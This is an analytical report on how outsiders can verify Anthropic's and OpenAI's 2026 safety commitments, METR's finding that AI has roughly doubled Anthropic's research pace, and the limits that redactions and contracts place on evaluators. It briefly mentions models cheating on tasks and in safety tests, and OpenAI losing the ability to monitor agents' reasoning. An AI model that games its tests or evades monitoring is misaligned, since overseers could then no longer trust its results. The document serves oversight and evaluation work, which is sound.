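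To confirm the delay, an assessor would first need a plan with a November start date that Anthropic wrote before it decided to wait. Board papers or chip reservations would be enough, if the assessor can verify when staff created them. These records should also show whether the run could have started on time. If some of the chips were due to arrive only in January, Anthropic would have lost the six weeks anyway. The scheduler's log should show that no pretraining run of the planned size began before January.

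The compute ledger might be more informative than either of these, because it would show how Anthropic used the reserved chips in the meantime. If the company used them for six weeks of reinforcement learning on existing models, it would have kept its promise about pretraining but perhaps not slowed its progress much. The delay would probably have had a larger effect if Anthropic had used the chips for safety experiments or left them idle.

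Staffing records provide another check. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others in November. An assessor could compare the teams' headcounts before and after the transfers, which would mean less if Anthropic hired 100 people to replace those who left. Code records would show what the transferred staff actually worked on.

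Checking the 14-day rule requires different records:

1. The date on which training ended, and a definition of "ended". If researchers use a nearly finished version of the model for a month, the waiting period will have little effect.
2. A list of all new models, including those that Anthropic decided did not advance the frontier, with the reasons.
3. A log of every internal use of the new model during the 14 days, by team and project.
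4. A random sample of the work that staff labelled as safety research, which the rule exempts.

The sample of safety research matters because the same work can advance both safety and capabilities. A researcher who uses the new model to find tasks on which Claude cheats is doing alignment work, but the company could later use the repaired tasks to train a more capable model. An assessor would have to decide how many such cases to allow, preferably before looking at the log.

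Even full compliance might not slow research much. If a developer finished a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research 23% of the time. But researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the difference between the two. That loss would be small if the models were nearly equal, and much larger if the new one could do work the old one couldn't.

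Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a sceptical software blogger, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed, and that Amodei doesn't say anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log. Outsiders can easily check another of Anthropic's measures, a pause in the general release of new frontier models, because they would notice if one went on sale.

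There is a little outside evidence for the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic told prospective investors, in its share offering filing of 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November announcement. It doesn't show how much the delay hurt Anthropic or whether the company has kept the 14-day rule.

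Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried in September that people were talking about verifying commitments to slow down before there was a science to support it. She noted that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. This is a serious problem for a claim that a model is safe, but much less so for a claim that a particular computing job didn't start before January. Anthropic could make its next delay much easier to verify by giving an assessor, in advance, the original schedule and a written definition of the run it plans to postpone.

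### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, so they could in principle check the 14-day rule while it is in force. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to such evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access. Later that month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

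Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most extensive so far. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October and described the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not knowing the architecture could be a problem for a speed assessment, because human researchers might have sped up progress by developing a new architecture without AI help.

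Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the second tier have more access and don't need approval to publish, though Anthropic can still redact their reports. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. By the end of November, Amodei had made embedded evaluators one of five principles he wanted in federal legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

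Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whereas six researchers with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He is surely right about a review of the entire company, but a narrow question about research speed seems more manageable for six people, particularly if they can query data directly instead of reading everything.

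Companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Reuters learned of two safeguards under discussion in October, when the companies were also negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Company employees would watch the evaluators, and people embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. Both safeguards could weaken the assessment. Staff may speak less freely in interviews if a colleague is watching. If nobody can work at two developers at once, it becomes harder to measure their speeds in the same way, and each evaluator depends more on a single company's goodwill.

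The worry about leaks is reasonable, though. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that interfere less with the assessment. A company could show its most sensitive records to only part of the assessment team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use AI to summarise records it can't share directly.

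### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and two of them said the company had linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details in that statement, but thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the company did say the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

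Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

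Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, and he denied leaking any. According to the researchers' joint letter, his work included talking to people at other companies about keeping AI systems monitorable, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

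Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the material that the researchers allegedly mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain internal systems to an evaluator may reveal more than the company's rules permit, especially if the rules are vague. A company could reduce this risk by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an assessor and the name of someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases.

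Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to everyone still at OpenAI not to work closely with outside safety groups. If her former colleagues agree, future assessors may get cautious answers even from people with nothing to hide. The three also feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. This is some evidence that the relationship survived, although much of the work may have happened before the dispute became public.

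### When the company picks its own assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which doesn't take money from AI companies, meets the financial condition fairly well. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Avoiding operational dependence is much harder, because an embedded evaluator works in the company's offices and on its computers.

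Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI and now chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". There is direct evidence that such pressure can affect a report. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They deserve credit for admitting this influence, but readers can't know how the report would have looked without it.

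A company can also influence the result through its choice of assessor, without pressuring anyone. Suppose five honest assessors, given the same records, would estimate accelerations of 1.4x, 1.6x, 1.9x, 2.2x and 2.5x because they make different assumptions about baselines and AI's contribution. A company that wanted a low number could choose the assessor whose past writing was most sceptical of fast progress. The public would then see an estimate of 1.4x, although the median of the five was 1.9x.

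Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people who move between AI companies and auditing firms wait before starting their new roles. They also recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and a government-backed body that would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States in a similar way, but those companies still choose their own auditors, so accreditation alone wouldn't solve the problem in the example. An independent body could instead assign an assessor at random from an approved list, or give the same records to two assessors and publish both estimates.

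## What outside reviews of Anthropic found in 2026

In 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's evidence about automated research. In May it reviewed one section of the company's February Risk Report. On 5 November it published a review of the same section in the August Risk Report, along with an 11-week assessment in which it estimated that the pace of research had doubled. In both Risk Report reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it thought Anthropic had argued its case badly in the February report and understated the acceleration in the August one.

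### The February Risk Report

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to show this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

Many of METR's objections concerned a survey of employees who had used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic, in its summary, had mistakenly counted one respondent's missing answer as a negative one.

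A single response can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 16 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 15 say no while one skips the question. The company can truthfully report that nobody who answered said yes. If it reports 16 noes, readers won't know that one person, perhaps the one who had used the model most, might have disagreed. Even 15 real noes are fairly weak evidence, because if 18% of all the company's researchers would say yes, about 5% of random samples of 15 would still contain only noes.

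METR's broader objection, that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, turned out to matter more than the survey's flaws. By November, METR believed this acceleration was happening.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion in May because of evidence from outside the report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a widely used model, but it would be worthless for one that only Anthropic's employees can use. METR's later findings depended heavily on such internal models.

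Anthropic also gave METR non-public details of its follow-up with survey participants, and METR still had non-public evidence from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public document. METR released two versions of its May review because Anthropic planned to revise the public report. It told readers to prefer the original, which assesses the Risk Report as METR first received it. This was a good decision, since a review of only the corrected text would have hidden how weak the first argument was.

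METR recommended that future reports use a larger survey with more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to publish other kinds of evidence that would reveal an acceleration earlier.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages. In it the company revealed its unreleased Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe this research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

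Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for this report, as thezvi pointed out. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its own longer assessment, for which it had a private version of the report and a lot of internal data to compare with the public text.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

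A model could cross a warning threshold and still pose little risk, because the threshold is about how fast capabilities are improving, whereas the risk also depends on what present models can do and how closely people supervise them. For example, a model might double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while researchers still make all the important decisions. The danger would then come mainly from its successors, which would arrive sooner than the company had planned.

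Anthropic could also have understated the acceleration without writing anything false. The company compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its earlier one. Suppose the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, and Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed. A reader of that statement alone might not realise that the overall pace had nearly doubled.

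METR drew its conclusion partly from the private version of the report, so the public can't repeat the comparison. METR says its review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

The review was also somewhat out of date when it appeared, because nearly four months had passed since 15 July. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months. It had certainly finished training two more models.

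### How METR carried out the 11-week assessment

METR worked on the longer assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had begun arranging it earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. The assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme that Anthropic announced in the autumn.

METR wanted to answer three questions:

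1. Were the capabilities of Anthropic's models improving faster than before?
2. How much of any acceleration was due to AI?
3. Would any important bottleneck prevent further acceleration?

Before it saw the data, METR had reason to expect a modest answer to the first question, because research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements and progress has depended on rapidly growing compute. METR therefore thought a marked acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in some other input. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's researchers thus had no obvious wish to find a doubling, which makes their finding a little more credible.

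Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data it had supplied. METR could publish only a summary, which thezvi quotes. The material included:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks, grading answers and the amounts that agents spent on those tasks
- historical data on algorithmic efficiency, on the strength of models after pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on how efficiently Anthropic used its chips and data
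- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and records that credited progress to particular members of staff
- surveys in which each team estimated its own uplift from AI
- counts of code and pull requests for the whole company and for some research teams
- spending on AI agents over time, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- Anthropic's own analyses of unsettled questions, and forecasts for a future model

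METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic defined in advance a wide range of subjects that the interviews could cover, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

This is much more than METR had for its May review, and the historical data allowed comparisons with earlier years. But 15 interviews with key staff are better for learning how a company understands its own progress than for discovering projects it left out.

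METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believes to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring this kind of acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. An outsider would find it very hard to interpret a company's internal metrics in 11 weeks without such help, but METR could also have inherited a mistake from them. For example, if both employees believed that an old model had finished training two months later than it did, METR might have used the wrong date in its own calculations.

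At the end, METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). One year of progress at the new rate therefore equals about 23 months at the earlier rate, and the confidence interval corresponds to a range of 18 to about 34 months.

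METR also believes, based on all the evidence it saw, that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The judgement rightly covers a wider range than the confidence interval. A confidence interval of this kind normally reflects random errors in the scores, but not the possibility that the index contains the wrong tasks, that October 2025 is the wrong date for the break, or that the earlier period was unusual. The calculations with Epoch's public scores showed that such choices can determine whether the result is a large acceleration or almost none.

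Most of the METR staff who worked on the project support the estimate of about 2x, but METR reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement among them even after they had seen the internal data.

Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. About six weeks before thezvi wrote about METR's report, it reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It reported about 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. The 1.5x figure is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict the other estimates. METR's figure is higher than 1.7x because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

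A small change in the acceleration factor can imply a large change in the latest results. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year, and ten months after the break its best model scores 17 points higher than its best model at the break. That is 20.4 points a year, or 1.7x the old pace. Two months later, a new internal model brings the total gain to 22.8 points, or 1.9x for the full year. The company has gained 5.8 points in those two months, nearly three times its old pace.

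The rise from 1.7x to 1.9x is only weak evidence that Anthropic sped up further during the autumn. The company would have gained 3.4 points in those two months even at 1.7x, and a difference of 2.4 points is about the size expected from errors in two test scores.

Both estimates rely on scores from Anthropic's own index. Any flaw in that index would affect both in the same way, so neither estimate confirms the other. METR, with access to the underlying data, checked how Anthropic had arrived at its figure and extended the calculation to newer models. For an independent measurement, METR would have to run the unreleased models on its own tests.

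### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the new pace. This is METR's firmest statement about causes, and compute records are a good basis for it. In its summary, METR does not say the same about compute for experiments, which might also have helped researchers work faster.

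METR thinks Anthropic's extensive use of AI in its research probably accounts for a majority of the present acceleration. Infobae reports an estimate of about 80%, which it says METR considers very uncertain. METR wrote only "a majority" in its summary, and that wording is safer to rely on. If the pace has risen to 1.9x, a bare majority would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.5x, and 80% would mean about 1.7x.

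METR also believes that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For example, a company might work at 1.6 times its old pace in December 2025, with 0.4 of the increase coming from a new training method and 0.2 from AI. By October 2026 it might work at twice its old pace, with 0.2 coming from the training method and 0.8 from AI. AI would then account for 80% of the increase over the old pace, but the total would have grown less than AI's contribution because the training method's benefit had shrunk. It would therefore be wrong to attribute 80% of the whole year's additional progress to AI. METR doesn't do this, since its estimate applies only to October 2026.

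KSL reports that the METR researchers described AI's role in the improvement as their guess. Part of their reasoning is to rule out faster growth in compute and ask what else could have doubled the pace. This works only if the list of possible causes is complete. METR could examine headcount and the records that credit progress to individuals, so it had a chance to notice a hiring spree or a few brilliant discoveries, but slight improvements in how many teams were organised would have been much harder to notice.

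METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence, although they look more direct. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express gives this figure as an average, while Infobae writes "up to" 12 times. The estimate was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

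According to Infobae, METR gave the polls so little weight partly because employees answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. With the illustrative labour exponent of 0.3 from earlier, a true uplift of 3x would make research about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times for 12x. A fourfold overestimate of uplift would therefore raise the estimated pace of research by only about 50%.

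METR fairly describes the interviews and surveys as "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace, but the polls would also be consistent with a wide range of other results. The rise from about 6x to 12x may be slightly more informative than either number, although some employees may have been excited about a new model.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. In METR's understanding, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", as KSL quotes them, that suggested it might do so soon. Anthropic's internal documents on autonomous research might show how strong those signs are, but the public has only METR's brief description.

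### Whether the acceleration could continue

METR looked for limits that might stop Anthropic from improving its models over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in useful algorithmic ideas, compute for training, compute for experiments, or data. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration as capabilities improved.

METR has little confidence in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. If the assessment had ended a few weeks earlier, it might well have published a different answer, and a few more weeks of data might have changed the answer again.

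The finding also covers only a fairly short period. A company may have enough data for another year of training but run short the year after. METR would probably also have missed any bottleneck that nobody at Anthropic had noticed, because it relied on the company's data and explanations.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so this part of the assessment is particularly hard for outsiders to judge. For example, a reader might want to know whether Anthropic has plenty of data because it has found new sources or because its models generate their own. The answer could affect how long the supply will last, but competitors would also like to know it.

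### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

METR gives three reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. First, some growth rates had increased further shortly before METR finished its review, so an average over the year could be lower than the current pace. Second, Anthropic is still automating research tasks, which could speed up progress again. Third, the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Model 2 may be an example, since it scores only slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI.

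METR also gives three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, one of which is that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. If so, the measured pace would be the same, but AI would have caused less of the acceleration, and the faster pace might not last if the other causes were temporary.

Another reason is that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a program or a language model can grade such tasks, whereas "messy" tasks are harder to define. Suppose that half of what matters in a model is its ability on easily verified tasks, and that this half is improving twice as fast as before while the other half is improving at the old rate. Overall progress would then be 1.5 times as fast as before, not twice as fast.

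The third reason is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This could matter a great deal because METR compares the present with that period. A return to normal growth would look like acceleration even if Anthropic had found no better way of working.

METR doesn't say how much each of these factors might change its estimate, though their effects can't all be large. Having three on each side doesn't mean they cancel out. The slow baseline and the easily graded tasks affect the published measurement. The recent rises in growth rates point the other way and may rest partly on evidence that readers can't see.

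### What readers can check for themselves

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says its report does not achieve "evidence transparency" because the redactions leave readers with too little evidence to judge those conclusions. To reduce the problem, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and some notes in the text cover all the redactions that were important for its conclusions, though METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

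The main findings differ considerably in how much an outsider can do with them.

| Finding | What a reader can check | What rests on METR's word |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Whether it fits Anthropic's earlier published figures, and how released models score on Epoch's public index | The scores and dates of the unreleased models, and whether the list of models is complete |
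| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Very little, because Anthropic does not publish its compute records | The amounts of compute and how they changed |
| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | Whether it is plausible, given Anthropic's published automation index and simple models of research | The efficiency data, the headcount and the records of who contributed to progress |
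| Staff report an uplift of about 12x | Whether such an uplift would be compatible with a doubled pace | The answers from individual teams |
| AI does not yet make major contributions on its own | Whether it fits Anthropic's other public statements | The interviews and internal documents |
| No significant bottleneck for 12 months | Almost nothing | The whole analysis |

Readers can check more about the past pace of research than about its future pace. This is unfortunate, since a past doubling of that pace is less worrying than one that quickly leads to another.

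Several facts suggest that METR described the evidence honestly. It takes no money from Anthropic, criticised the company in May, and reported several findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. It also published reasons to doubt its own estimate. But METR could still have misinterpreted the data, and no second team has checked its interpretation.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the public report contains only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true of the acceleration, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Someone who saw the full report might therefore become less certain. It would be a mistake to treat the redactions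 themselves as evidence of a higher number.

### Anthropic's response and the disputed threshold

Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote in his statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, though he defended them. He added that in the coming weeks Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

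That last point was already in dispute. In the week of METR's reports, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold already. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, and wrote that her opinions were her own.

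Her case is fairly strong if one accepts METR's judgement. A pace of about 2x is the doubling the policy requires, and if AI accounted for most of the acceleration, that should satisfy the requirement of a plausible connection to automated research. METR also found no bottleneck, which supports the policy's remaining condition, that the acceleration would increase further if the trend continued.

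Anthropic could reply that the measured figure is 1.9x, not 2x. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough guide to probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that AECI growth has more than doubled, so the measurement alone can't settle whether it has.

A better reply is that METR's baseline differs from the one the policy requires. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed significantly, but METR used an average from March 2024 to October 2025. On Epoch's public index, Anthropic's models gained about 12.9 points a year up to September 2025 but 15.5 points a year up to February 2025, because the months in between were slow. If the AECI shows the same pattern, the faster baseline would reduce METR's 1.9x to about 1.6x. It might not, since it contains different tasks. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the AECI scores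 for those months.

It is also unclear what the policy means by "aggregate capabilities". METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about other tasks. If abilities on those other tasks are improving at roughly the old rate, Anthropic may be further from a true doubling than the AECI indicates.

Under the policy, it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling, even if it hasn't measured one. It would be hard for Anthropic to say that it may imminently meet the threshold while denying that it expects to, although "may" leaves it some room. METR wrote that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A firmer answer would depend on Anthropic's baseline and internal forecasts, which the public doesn't have.

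Cotra is more concerned about what follows if the acceleration compounds. She writes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. For example, if research speed doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, a company now working at twice that pace would complete the next two years' worth in one year, the following two in six months, and the two after that in three months. But METR has measured only one doubling, which it attributes partly to causes other than AI, and that is too little to show whether or how soon another will follow.

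## Who decides what an assessor may publish

An assessor who has seen a company's internal data can publish only what the contract between them allows. METR could state its main conclusions about Anthropic but had to leave out most of the evidence behind them. Other assessors have worked under different terms. People often call all such terms "editorial control", but a contract can contain at least five rights that affect a report in different ways.

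### Five rights over a report

Suppose an assessor estimates that a developer's pace of progress has doubled in a year, with a plausible range of 1.5x to 2.8x, and notices that most of the rise came in the last two months. Any of the rights below could result in a published report that misleads many readers even though every sentence in it is true.

| Right | What it allows | How a true report could still mislead |
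|---|---|---|
| To comment before publication | The company reads a draft and suggests changes, which the assessor may reject | The assessor agrees to move the recent rise to an appendix, where few people read about it |
| To redact confidential facts | The company removes non-public information | One set of data gave 1.4x and another gave 2.6x. The company removes the second because it reveals how many chips it owns, and the assessor's conclusion of 2x now looks exaggerated |
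| To approve the text | The company can stop publication of all or part of the report | The company approves a chapter on speed but blocks one on weak monitoring, and readers assume that nobody found a problem with monitoring |
| To control conclusions | The company decides what the assessor concludes from the evidence | The company insists on "at least 1.5x", which is accurate but hides the best estimate |
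| To disclose removals | The assessor may say that the company removed something, and whether the findings depend on it | The assessor truthfully says that no removal affects the estimate of speed. One of the removed passages described a model that cheated in safety tests |

The right to comment is the mildest of the company's four rights, and it is often useful, since the company may notice that the assessor has dated a model wrongly. But comments can also change how a report presents its findings. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback, as Reuters reported. They said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. An assessor could let readers see this influence by publishing the company's comments with its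 own replies, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews.

Strictly, editorial control is the power to approve a text or decide its conclusions, but a broad right to redact can have nearly the same effect. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the AI company's consent. If almost everything the firm learns inside the company is confidential, the company in practice approves almost the whole text. Even a finding such as "1.9x" is non-public until someone publishes it, because the assessor calculated it from confidential scores. A contract that protects an assessor's conclusions therefore needs to define how detailed a conclusion may be.

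### METR's terms with Anthropic

For the 11-week assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. According to the German translation of the report on uncutnews.ch, METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. thezvi calls this disclosure METR's only recourse. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report.

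METR could say that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, ETV Bharat reports. The line between conclusions METR could publish freely and evidence that could be redacted therefore depended partly on precision. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed a safety threshold set at 2x may need the more detailed estimates.

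These terms were still much better than those of METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to describe the models as audited.

By 2025, METR could publicly discuss redactions to its reports. When a reader asked about those in its report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed them: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives a similar assurance that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions,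 except where the report notes otherwise.

The November report on Anthropic carries the opposite warning. Because METR was free to give either message, readers know that they have to rely on its judgement much more for the November report than for the earlier ones. If METR had been allowed to say only that "some information is missing", the reports would have looked equally well supported.

METR also restricts itself. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) summarises METR's confidentiality policy, under which staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved may know the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, and they refer to these models by codename. Companies are probably more willing to share data with an organisation that has such rules. The disadvantage is that most METR employees can't check their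 colleagues' work against the full evidence. Ajeya Cotra, for example, had to rely on the redacted public report when she argued in public that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

An assessor that uses only public material doesn't need a company's permission to publish. METR's *Featured Research* lists its risk assessments and marks the evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, as having "no company involvement". METR could do these evaluations on its own because anyone can download the models. It couldn't have measured the speed of DeepSeek's internal research this way.

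### Why the report lacked evidence transparency

METR uses "evidence transparency" to mean that the public should be able to assess the evidence for itself, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere, and reach its own conclusions. An assessor could describe its methods, its funding and every limit on its access without meeting this condition, because readers still wouldn't know what evidence it saw.

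METR's report fell short partly because of the redactions and partly because much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. If the missing evidence were a single unambiguous number, readers would lose little by trusting METR to report it correctly. When the evidence is ambiguous, they also have to trust how METR weighed the possible interpretations.

Readers also can't fully reconcile METR's finding with Epoch AI's public index, which shows little sign of a second acceleration starting in late 2025. The redacted evidence might explain the difference, but without it readers can only list possible explanations.

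Readers may also be unable to see the evidence behind an assessment that has no redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a report is. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR noted that there were no specific redactions for it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, whose results Anthropic summarised without including the underlying material. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

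### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

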